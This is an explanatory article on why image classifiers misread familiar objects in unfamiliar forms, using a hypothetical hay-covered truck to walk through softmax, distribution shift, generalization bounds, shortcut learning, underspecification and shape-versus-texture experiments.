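# Why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar objects, and the case for symbolic representation: the example of a truck carrying hay

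## The hay truck example and the ideas needed to follow it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "truck", "barn" or "dog". Almost every classifier in use today learned to do this from pictures that people had labelled, without a programmer defining what a truck is. Classifiers work very well on pictures that resemble the ones they learned from, but they are less reliable when a familiar kind of object looks unfamiliar. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some think more and better examples would be enough, while others think the program needs an explicit description of what makes something a truck.

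Suppose a classifier has learned from thousands of pictures of box vans, tankers and tippers (trucks with a bed that tilts to drop the load), and is then given a photograph of a truck carrying hay. The hay covers the bed and hangs over the sides, hiding almost everything except the cab and the bottoms of the wheels. Most people would see a truck straight away, but the classifier outputs "haystack", or perhaps "barn".

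The hay truck is an illustration with no known author, and it is not based on a recorded incident. Similar examples have been published. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of a ship in dry dock, which a person would still recognise but a classifier might reject because its training pictures nearly always showed ships on water. Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. The AI Incident Database lists a real case from 2021, in which a Tesla seemed to detect an endless trail of traffic lights on a highway because a truck was hauling a load of them.

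People use examples like the hay truck to support two claims. The first is that a system that learns only from examples fails on such a picture. An article in Communications of the ACM, which uses arithmetic as its example, argues that a system that learned from examples "will always fail" on data outside their range. The second claim is that a system with an explicit account of what a truck is would not fail, because a truck loaded with hay still has a cab, wheels and a bed for carrying goods. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues similarly in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that operations on symbols apply "independently of any similarity to known examples".

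Even if learning from examples does fail on the hay truck, symbolic representation may not solve the problem. A system with a perfect definition of "truck" still has to find a cab and wheels among the pixels, and the hay makes that harder too. Scientific American also reports disagreement about the cause, with some researchers blaming the classic mistakes of neural networks on a lack of data or computing power and others seeing a fundamental inability to generalise.

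### How a classifier learns

In ordinary programming, a person writes rules and the computer applies them to data. The textbook Deep Learning with Python explains that in machine learning, the computer instead receives the data with the right answers and searches for rules that connect them. Inferring a rule from observed examples is called induction.

For a classifier, the examples are labelled pictures. Slides from ALERT (2019) say these are usually made by scraping a huge number of images from the internet and having volunteers label the objects. The people labelling need some idea of what counts as each object. For *Truck Traffic Monitoring with Satellite Images* (2019), the annotators included semi-trailers, flatbeds, car carriers and transports of wind turbine blades. They left out vans, buses and pickups, including pickups pulling a trailer. The project therefore had an explicit definition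 of "truck", but the network received only the pictures and the annotators' labels.

The network itself is a long chain of calculations in layers. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* describes how the colours and brightnesses of individual pixels give way, layer by layer, to more abstract descriptions of the image. What each layer does depends on its weights, which are just numbers, often many millions of them. At the end comes one score for each category. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

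pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score for category k, and the sum runs over all the categories. Take a classifier with only four categories and some invented scores for the hay truck:

| Category | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| haystack | 4 | 66% |
| barn | 3 | 24% |
| truck | 2 | 9% |
| car | 0 | 1% |

The classifier outputs "haystack" with a confidence (the probability of the category it chooses) of 66%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so some category has to have the highest probability, even if the pictured object is not on the list. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they would stay the same if every score in the table were ten lower, as if the picture offered much less evidence for every category.

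Training begins with random weights. For each picture, a loss function measures how far the output is from the label. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct category. If the hay truck had been in the training set, labeled "truck", its loss would have been −ln(0.09), or about 2.4. If the classifier had given "truck" 90%, the loss would have been about 0.1. Backpropagation then calculates how each weight affects the loss, and the training program changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. With this loss, the push on each category's score equals the gap between its probability and its target, which is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. One step on the hay truck would push the "truck" score up with a strength of 0.91 and the "haystack" score down with a strength of 0.66. After many such steps on many pictures, the average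 loss is low and training stops.

Noema describes the result of training geometrically. Images of chairs cluster together inside the network, which classifies a new object as a chair if its image lands close enough to that cluster. In this picture, the network misclassifies the hay truck because its image lands among those of haystacks.

### How developers test it

A network with millions of weights can memorise its training pictures, so low loss on them is little evidence that it can classify new ones. Developers therefore shuffle their labelled pictures, set some aside before training, and test the finished classifier on those. The best-known contest using this kind of test was based on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled images. Birchfield (2026) recounts in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that every team trained on the same set of about 1.2 million pictures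 in 1,000 categories and faced the same held-out test set. A classifier's error was the share of test pictures for which the right label was not among its five best guesses. The winning entry's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human.

These numbers are impressive, but they are almost no evidence of how well a classifier recognizes hay trucks. Shuffling guarantees that the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, in roughly the same proportions. Suppose that one truck picture in 10,000 shows a truck under hay. A test set with 1,000 trucks then has about a 90% chance of containing no hay trucks, so a classifier that gets every hay truck wrong can still get a near-perfect score.

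### What "out of distribution" means

A model's training distribution is how often different objects, backgrounds and views occur in the data it learned from. It can be quite lopsided within a single category. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, includes "truck" among its ten categories, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) lists the keywords associated with the pictures. In the original test set, dump trucks outnumber sound trucks (the kind that carry loudspeakers) by about seven to one.

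An input is out-of-distribution, or OOD, if the training distribution makes it very improbable or impossible. (Formal definitions usually concern whole collections of data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), for example, calls test data OOD when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from the one in training. People use the word of single pictures all the same.)

A picture can be unfamiliar because of how the object looks or because of what the object is. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent axes, with examples that suit a driving system. Covariate shift occurs when the system is used at night, when the categories are the same as before but everything looks different. Semantic shift occurs when it encounters a bicycle and has no category for bicycles. Under covariate shift, P(X), the distribution of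 images, changes between training and use, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label Y given the image X, stays the same. The term "semantic shift" is less settled. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses it for a change in the relationship between input and label, whereas *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), like most of this literature, uses it for the appearance of classes that were not in the training data.

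The hay truck is a case of covariate shift. "Truck" is on the classifier's list of labels and was always the right label for such a picture. Pictures like it have merely become more common, for example because someone moved the camera from a city to a farming district. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls such data "covariate-shifted ID" (ID for in-distribution), meaning that the look has changed but the category is still a known one. The correct response depends on whether the category is known. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that the model should make no prediction for an object from a new class. For the hay truck, declining to answer would be safer than answering "haystack", but the correct output is "truck".

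Deep Learning with Python gives the comparable example of a leopard-print sofa, which a model trained on ImageNet will label a leopard. The book says this happens because the training data contained no sofas. If so, this is semantic shift, and none of the model's labels would have been right.

The boundary between semantic shift and covariate shift depends on the list of categories. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) assumes that a semantic feature s and a covariate feature c determine an image, and that only s influences the label. For the hay truck, s is the truck and c is everything else, including the hay. But the paper also points out that one large version of ImageNet has labels such as "beach" and "snow", which other datasets would treat as background. Hay can likewise be either background or a label. If the list includes "haystack", the photograph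 contains evidence for two labels, and "haystack" fairly describes most of its pixels. The paper also measures shift in levels, which seems right for loads of hay. A flatbed with three bales is a slightly unusual truck, and as more are added, no single bale puts it out of distribution.

### Rare or absent, mislabelled or missed

Having few hay trucks in the training data is different from having none. Training lowers the average loss, so each picture counts in proportion to its share of the total. One hay truck among 10,000 pictures affects the weights, but only slightly, and the other 9,999 can outweigh it. If there are none, nothing in training directly corrects the answer "haystack" for a hay truck, and the classifier's response to one is a side effect of what it learned from other pictures.

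A network can misclassify most objects in a category simply because it saw few examples in training. In a teaching exercise with four categories, Birchfield trained a network on 90 pictures of trucks and 400 of each other category. Of 150 test trucks, the network labelled 13 correctly and 103 as automobiles. Random guessing would have got about 37 right. The exercise differs from the hay truck example because these were ordinary trucks and the whole category was scarce, but it shows that errors tend to go to a common category that looks similar.

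Labelling an object wrongly is different from failing to detect it. A classifier takes the whole picture and always outputs some category. A car needs an object detector, a program that finds the objects in a scene and marks where each one is. In the simplest design, which Birchfield's notes build step by step, a classifier examines one small window of the image after another, and the detector keeps only the windows that score above a threshold. If no window over the hay truck passes, the detector outputs no object there. For a driver, this is worse than the label "haystack", which at least puts an obstacle in the right place, though the software may wrongly predict that the obstacle will stay still.

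### What the training data would have to be like

A classifier that had learned from many hay trucks labeled "truck" would not make this mistake, so the example works only if such trucks are very rare or missing in the training data. Hay also has to appear mostly in pictures with some other label, so that it counts as evidence for "haystack" or "barn". And most of the trucks in the data have to be in plain view. A classifier that had learned from many trucks under tarpaulins, timber or snow might well rely on the cab and the wheels, which the hay leaves visible.

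"Training data" here has to mean everything the model ever learned from. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from trucks with just 15 pictures of each, and it reached 63.6% accuracy on new pictures. A larger network that had already learned from ImageNet reached 98.1% with the same 30 pictures, after training only a new final layer. (As Birchfield notes, the comparison is somewhat unfair, because ImageNet already contains cats and several kinds of vehicle.)

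A model also won't necessarily fail just because trucks and hay never occurred together in its training data. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, a vision-language model (one trained on images together with text). They used two standard tests in which the model must find the right picture for a caption, and kept only the cases where the objects had each occurred in the training data but never all in the same example. CLIP did about as well on these as on familiar combinations.

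The geometric mean of how often each object had occurred separately predicted success. With 10,000 examples of trucks and 100 of hay, the mean is 1,000; with a single example of hay, it drops to 100. The rarest object therefore limits performance the most, and a model trained on many examples of both trucks and hay has a fair chance of handling the two together. Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether a model can handle objects that appear in the same picture. The hay truck is probably harder, because the hay also hides much of the truck.

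## What learning theory says about examples outside the training data

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule inferred from examples will work on new ones. Its best-known results apply when the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. For a classifier trained on city trucks and then shown trucks carrying hay, the results are weaker and mostly describe how the classifier could fail.

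### The guarantee for familiar pictures

Suppose a learner sees N labelled pictures and then picks one rule from a finite collection H. The rule's training error is the share of those N pictures it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new picture wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

|true error − training error| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2N )

where |H| is the number of rules. The assumption is that the N pictures are independent draws from the same distribution that the new pictures come from. Theorists abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

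*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises the derivation, which combines two facts. The first is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over random draws can stray from its expected value. For a single rule, the chance that the two errors differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). The second is that the chance of at least one rule in H being off by that much is at most |H| times this bound, which matters because the learner might pick any of them. Setting the larger bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. With 10,000 pictures, a million rules and δ = 5%, the errors differ by at most 3.0 percentage points.

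A neural network can represent far more than a million rules. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 25 million weights. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 800 million possible settings. With the 1.2 million training pictures of the ImageNet contest, the formula allows a gap of about 15, or 1,500 percentage points. No error rate can be higher than 100%, so the guarantee is "vacuous", meaning that it rules nothing out.

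Theorists have found better ways to measure the size of H than counting its members. PAC-Bayesian bounds, for example, usually add a complexity measure to the training error, as *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) explains. Some give meaningful numbers for neural networks. But according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), even the best are much weaker than the estimate from an ordinary held-out test, and they also assume i.i.d. data.

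The formula also applies to the held-out test. The classifier is already final when developers test it, so |H| is 1, and 10,000 test pictures are enough to estimate its true error to within 1.4 points. This estimate holds for a network of any size, but only for pictures from the same distribution as the test pictures.

### A worked example with two cues

An example with invented numbers shows how a classifier can be excellent on its training distribution and useless on hay trucks. Trucks and non-trucks are equally common, and the classifier can extract two cues from a picture:

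- The structure cue is a visible cab and wheels. It appears in 90% of truck pictures and 10% of the others.
- The surface cue is a smooth painted load area. It appears in 99% of truck pictures and 1% of the others.

Within each class the cues are independent, so having one makes a picture neither more nor less likely to have the other.

The odds that a picture shows a truck start at 1 to 1. A visible cab and wheels multiply the odds by 90/10, or 9, and a smooth painted load area multiplies them by 99. An ordinary truck with both cues gets odds of 9 × 99 = 891 to 1. A hay truck with a visible cab also gets the factor of 9, but the missing surface cue divides the odds by 99. The result is 9/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of 8.3%.

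| Cues in the picture | Share of trucks | Share of non-trucks | Odds of a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 89.1% | 0.1% | 891 to 1 |
| surface only | 9.9% | 0.9% | 11 to 1 |
| structure only | 0.9% | 9.9% | 1 to 11 |
| neither | 0.1% | 89.1% | 1 to 891 |

In every row, the surface cue determines which answer is more likely. The most accurate rule on this distribution therefore labels an image "truck" whenever the load area is smooth and painted, regardless of the cab. This surface rule is 99% accurate but misses every hay truck. The structure rule, which labels an image "truck" whenever it detects a cab and wheels, is only 90% accurate, but it correctly labels nine in ten hay trucks, provided the hay doesn't hide the cab.

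The figure of 8.3% is correct for the training distribution, where eleven out of twelve pictures with a cab and no smooth load area show something other than a truck. If the classifier adds up evidence as scores, the cab contributes ln 9, or about +2.2, and the missing smooth load area contributes −ln 99, or about −4.6. The total is −2.4, which softmax converts to the same 8.3%. A classifier that had correctly learned that cabs indicate trucks would therefore still answer "not a truck".

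Now suppose that someone moves the camera to a farming district, where half of all trucks carry hay and everything else stays the same:

| Rule | Accuracy on the training distribution | Share of hay trucks caught | Accuracy when half of trucks carry hay |
|---|---|---|---|
| surface cue | 99% | 0% | 74.25% |
| structure cue | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| either cue | 94.5% | 90% | 92% |

The best rule in the farming district is to answer "truck" if either cue is present, but this rule is 4.5 points worse than the surface rule on the training distribution. The surface rule has higher overall accuracy than the structure rule until about 18% of trucks carry hay, so a developer who watches only that figure could miss the problem for a long time.

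### What theory can guarantee after a shift

If the training data contains a few hay trucks, a version of the original guarantee still holds. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a version that depends on how much rarer an event can be in training than in use. Suppose that one truck in 10,000 carries hay in training and half do in use, so hay trucks are 5,000 times rarer in training. The theorem then requires about 5,000 times as many training pictures as it would without a shift, and slightly more because of a logarithmic factor. If the training distribution contains no hay trucks, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of pictures.

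Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that still applies in that case. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the distribution in use the target, T. For every rule h in H,

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

(The full theorem has another term for estimating d from a limited number of pictures, which shrinks as the number grows.)

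The error on S is how often the rule fails on ordinary city pictures, and a held-out test measures it well. The divergence, d, measures how much city and farm pictures differ in ways that affect the rules in H. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of city pictures and some fraction of farm pictures, and d is twice the largest difference between these fractions for any pair. Finding d requires farm pictures but no labels. The term λ is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is large, no rule in H handles both ordinary trucks and hay trucks well.

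The proof compares h with the best joint rule, which achieves λ. On farm pictures, h can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on farm pictures exceeds their rate on city pictures by at most ½ d. On city pictures, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Suppose the learner in the worked example can choose only between the surface rule and the structure rule. The two rules disagree on 10.8% of city pictures and 30.6% of farm pictures, so half the divergence is the difference, 19.8%. The structure rule has the lowest combined error, with 10% in each place, so λ is 20%.

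| | Surface rule | Structure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Error on S | 1% | 10% |
| ½ d(S, T) | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| λ | 20% | 20% |
| Bound on the error on T | 40.8% | 49.8% |
| Actual error on T | 25.75% | 10% |

The bound holds for both rules but ranks them in the wrong order. The divergence and λ are the same for every rule in H, so the bound differs between rules only through the error on S, which is lower for the surface rule.

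A developer also can't calculate λ without labelled hay trucks. People's ability to recognise both kinds of truck doesn't guarantee that λ is small. If the people labelling the farm pictures put loaded trucks under "haystack", λ would be large even if the pictures looked the same as before. More generally, *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that zero divergence may not be enough for a classifier to work in a new domain.

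The divergence has the opposite weakness, because it can be huge when nothing important has changed. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network trained to tell cats from dogs on pictures that all happen to have a red pixel in the top left corner. In the pictures it sees after training, that pixel is yellow. Nobody would expect the network to fail, but the divergence can reach its maximum, which makes the bound vacuous.

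Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested how well the theory predicts real results. They trained about 12,000 networks on three collections of images, one of them handwritten digits rotated by various angles, and tested each network on a kind of image missing from its training. They then ranked the networks by different measures and compared each ranking with the order of the networks' actual errors on the new images, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One version of the full bound reached 0.51, but only 0.15 without λ, which a developer wouldn't know. The error on held-out images of the familiar kind reached 0.71 on its own. Many networks also did well on the new images even though these were easy to tell apart from the old ones. Ordinary test accuracy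 is therefore a better guide than the bound, but networks in the study with the same test accuracy still varied a lot on unfamiliar images.

### Shortcuts and false structures

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the object a member of the category. In the worked example, the smooth painted load area is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks come from relying on shortcuts. Their examples include networks that recognise cows by the grass around them, and a network meant to detect pneumonia that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray.

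Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind. When the shapes could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the locations. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues note that the network could not have learned from the training pictures that people wanted it to use shape.

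*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* gives the clearest case in real photographs. In PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection, about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the corner naming their source. One classifier, an older type that isn't a neural network, relied on the tag. When the researchers added it to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They also tested a neural network on the horse pictures, and its output hardly changed when they cut the tag out. But it relied on another shortcut, the plain blue padding around the edges of aeroplane pictures.

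Networks learn shortcuts partly because of how they are trained. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple cue that works. Once the surface cue has raised the probability of "truck" to 99% on an ordinary truck, the gradient on the "truck" score has a magnitude of only 0.01, so the network learns little more about cabs.

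*What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (Thesing, Antun and Hansen, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a person in a foreign country has to work out what the local word for "fire truck" means. She sees many pictures and hears the word whenever one of them shows a fire truck. Every picture of a fire truck also has a small horizontal blue line, and no other picture does. The word could therefore mean "fire truck", "horizontal blue line", "blue line" or just "line". If she settles on "horizontal blue line", she will get every answer right on test pictures that follow the same pattern, but miss every fire truck in pictures without the line.

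Thesing and colleagues use the term "false structure" for a rule that agrees with the correct one on all the training examples but differs from it elsewhere. They conjecture that current training methods force networks to learn false structures that are simpler than the correct rule and correlate well with it, but can give a different answer after a tiny change to the picture. As evidence they cite experiments in which changing a single pixel changed a network's answer. They say nobody could prove the conjecture by mathematics alone, and compare it to a postulate in physics.

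False structures almost certainly exist, but the definition is very broad. Any truck classifier that is perfect on its training pictures and wrong about one other picture has learned a false structure, so the term doesn't distinguish a nearly perfect classifier from a very poor one. Thesing and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how likely a picture is to be one on which the learned rule and the correct rule differ. It is also doubtful that training forces a particular outcome, because the same training procedure can produce networks with different weaknesses.

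### Underspecification

In the worked example, the surface rule is the best one for the training distribution, so a learner that finds the best rule will fail on hay trucks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and gives the example of a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, but they wouldn't be there if the classifier were used before a doctor examined the patient.

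Several rules can also fit the training data equally well. Suppose the structure cue were as reliable as the surface cue, appearing in 99% of trucks and 1% of other pictures. A learner could answer "truck" on seeing the surface cue, the structure cue, at least one of them, or only both together. All four rules would be exactly 99% accurate on the training distribution. But the two that require the surface cue, a smooth load area, would miss every hay truck, while the other two would recognise 99% of them. No held-out test from the same distribution could reveal this difference. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure could return many classifiers that score about equally well on held-out data.

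To show that this happens in practice, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test set, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on the ordinary pictures were not reliably the best on the pixelated ones.

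D'Amour and colleagues also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The 50 copies averaged 25.9% accuracy, and two copies gave different answers for 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% for ordinary pictures of the same categories. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because classifiers that are usually wrong can be wrong in many ways. The standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.2 points, so the seed explains almost none of the low average and mainly influenced which pictures each copy got wrong.

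D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 copies of a larger network that had first been trained on 300 million images. Accuracy on ObjectNet doubled to 52%, but two copies still disagreed on a quarter of the pictures. Two developers could therefore train classifiers the same way, get the same test score, and still get different answers for the hay truck.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

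A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Without such a bias, it couldn't learn at all. If pictures are 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, there are about 10³⁰ possible pictures, so a million labelled examples leave almost all of them unlabelled. For any unlabelled picture, exactly half of all the rules that fit the examples classify it as "truck" and half as "not a truck", so the examples alone give no reason to prefer either answer.

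The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this argument by showing that no algorithm can do well on every problem unless it makes strong assumptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that this matters less in practice than it seems. Almost all possible ways of labelling a set of pictures have no pattern, so no short computer program could reproduce them. Real problems are rarely like that, so a learner that prefers simple rules can succeed on many of them. According to the paper, neural networks have this preference.

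Preferring simple rules still leaves open what counts as simple. Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Let "grue" mean green until January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" only to people who already have words for green and blue. In a language whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date, green afterwards), "green" would have to be defined as grue until that date and bleen afterwards. Likewise, "has a cab and wheels" is a simple description of a truck for a person but a very complicated one for a program that starts from pixels.

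So no working classifier is purely inductive. Someone who objects that networks only learn from examples must mean that networks make the wrong assumptions, or too few. Geirhos and colleagues trace a network's assumptions to its architecture, its training data, its loss function and the procedure that adjusts its weights. Developers influence all four, and the weight-adjusting procedure tends to favour simple functions.

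Convolution builds into the architecture the assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole picture, so a filter that learns to respond to a wheel at the bottom left also responds to one at the bottom right. This also requires far fewer weights. Connecting every pixel of a 100 by 100 image to every point of an equally large layer takes 100 million weights, while a 3 by 3 filter has nine. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network couldn't have learned the location shortcut for stars and moons. However, they also cite cases in which moving a picture by a few pixels changed a network's answer, so convolution doesn't guarantee that position has no effect. In the hay truck example, convolution helps if the truck is in an unusual part of the picture, but it doesn't help the network deal with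 the hay.

Data augmentation puts an assumption into the training data. The developer adds altered copies of the pictures, for example mirrored or recoloured ones, and keeps the original labels, so the network learns that the alteration doesn't matter. In the worked example, a developer could cover the load area with a random pattern in half of the pictures in every category. If the pattern appeared only on trucks, it would become a new shortcut. For a picture with a cab and no smooth load area, the odds in favour of "truck" would then rise from 1:11 to about 4.6:1. The classifier would now recognise 90% of hay trucks, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures would drop from 99% to 94.5%. It learns this from examples, but the developer had to know that the load doesn't determine whether something is a truck.

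More varied training data can have the same effect without anyone designing the alterations. Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the diversity of the data matters in addition to the architecture and the size of the dataset. The two-cue example supports this. If more than 11% of the training trucks lack a smooth painted load area, because they carry timber or gravel, the classifier will favour "truck" for any picture with a visible cab, and so recognise most hay trucks without having seen one. This assumes that hay counts only as a missing surface cue. If the classifier has also learned that hay indicates a haystack, the cab must outweigh that evidence too.

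### When a rule does carry over

Aaronson and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for rules that depend on only a few features of the input. Suppose the correct rule uses at most k of n features, and the learner considers only rules that do the same. The number of training examples it needs is then roughly proportional to

(d + k log n) / ε

where ε is the error it can tolerate and d here measures how complicated the rules are once the features are known. The term k log n is the cost of finding out which features matter, and it grows slowly even if there are millions of them. With enough examples, any such rule that fits the training data will have an error of at most ε on the new distribution too, as long as the features used by it and by the correct rule are distributed as before. Everything else can change completely.

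The guarantee still holds for a truck carrying hay if both the correct rule and the learned rule depend only on the cab and wheels. It no longer holds if the learned rule also uses the load area, even though the hay doesn't affect the correct rule. The theorem also assumes that the features are already available. No single pixel shows whether a cab is visible, so something must first turn the pixels into features like "cab visible". Aaronson and colleagues extend their result to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, but "cab visible" isn't a weighted sum of pixels either.

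None of these theorems implies that a classifier trained without hay trucks will get them wrong. They give upper limits on its error, and a classifier with a limit of 100% may still make no errors. When a theorem's conditions don't hold, a network may recognise every hay truck or none, depending on which rule it learned in training. To find out which, researchers need pictures in which the cues suggest different answers.

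## Experiments with altered images

Researchers can find which cue a classifier relies on by changing one feature of the pictured object, such as its surface or outline, and checking whether the label changes. In most of these studies, they also show the pictures to people, because a network's failure on a picture that nobody can recognise is not evidence against it.

### Early studies, 2018 to 2022

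The best-known experiment tested whether people and image classifiers identify objects by shape or by texture. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes how Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and their colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat's silhouette filled with cracked grey elephant skin, or a bear made of aluminium cans. People who looked at hundreds of these pictures almost always named the shape. Four classifiers tended to name the texture, labelling the cat an elephant and the bear a can.

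Researchers usually summarise such a test with a number called the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the fraction of a network's answers that match the object whose shape is in the image rather than the object whose texture is, leaving out answers that match neither. It ranges from 0, when all the counted answers match the texture, to 1, when they all match the shape.

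Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, ran a similar test on VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, and filled each with the texture of something else. The network's top answer matched the shape for five pictures, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. Counting only the nine matches gives a shape bias of 56%. On average, the correct shape ranked 209th among the network's 1,000 categories.

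When shape and texture conflicted, VGG-19 usually gave an answer that matched neither. A later paper by the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, nonetheless sums up the results by saying that the networks went by texture, and gives the example of a teapot with the surface of a golf ball.

Baker and colleagues also found that texture mattered more than shape for animals, while shape mattered more for man-made objects. This is mildly encouraging for trucks, although the wrong texture still greatly reduced the network's accuracy on man-made objects.

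Baker and colleagues then tested which kind of shape information the networks used. Local shape is the curves and corners along a short stretch of edge, and global shape is how all the parts fit together. They took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and scrambled the parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. Then they altered the edges of the original silhouettes but kept the global shape. People had no difficulty with these pictures, while the networks could no longer classify them.

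Nicholas Baker and James Elder continued this work in 2022 with pictures of objects taken apart and put back together wrongly, which they called "Frankensteins". According to York University, where Elder works, they concluded that networks don't use the arrangement of parts the way people do, and Elder warned that this could be dangerous in real applications.

Other researchers left the object intact and changed its pose. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rotated three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects, including vehicles. A network that recognised the objects in their normal poses misclassified them in 97% of all possible poses. Gary Marcus often cites an example from the paper, an overturned school bus that a network labelled a snowplow. Nothing covered the bus, so a network can fail on a familiar vehicle even when all its usual surfaces are visible.

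### Is it really texture?

The shape bias measures only whether a network favors shape or texture, so a network can raise its score by getting worse at recognizing texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) therefore proposes an absolute score for how well a network processes shape, regardless of how it uses texture.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) took another approach, removing one cue at a time. It smoothed away the fine texture in some pictures and cut others into square tiles, which it then shuffled. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid disrupts the global shape, and shuffling a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the local shape too. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original performance without fine texture and 83% with nine shuffled tiles, but its accuracy dropped to 28% with 36 tiles.

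The claim in the title contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to. A network may prefer texture when texture and shape disagree, and still recognize the object in a picture whose texture is blurred. The 83% is also consistent with what Baker and colleagues found, since it means that ResNet-50 hardly needs the global shape. The 28% is harder to interpret, because cutting a picture into 36 tiles breaks up large patches of texture as well as edges. Still, ordinary ImageNet networks seem to rely on small details of both texture and shape, and to make little use of how the details fit together, so it is too simple to say that networks see texture and people see shape.

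### Recent comparisons with people

In a study published in the journal iScience in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared more than 200 networks with people. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that the networks differed widely in design and training. The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became plain black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. A third kind was filled with many small objects side by side, which kept the inner details but destroyed the typical outline.

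When the silhouette was the only clue, every network did worse than the people. No network fully reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions, but this is weaker evidence, because a network could fail that test by differing from people in a single condition. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions an odd mistake in which cats were classified as "crossword puzzle", which is one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and perhaps one of the few whose usual pictures are black and white.

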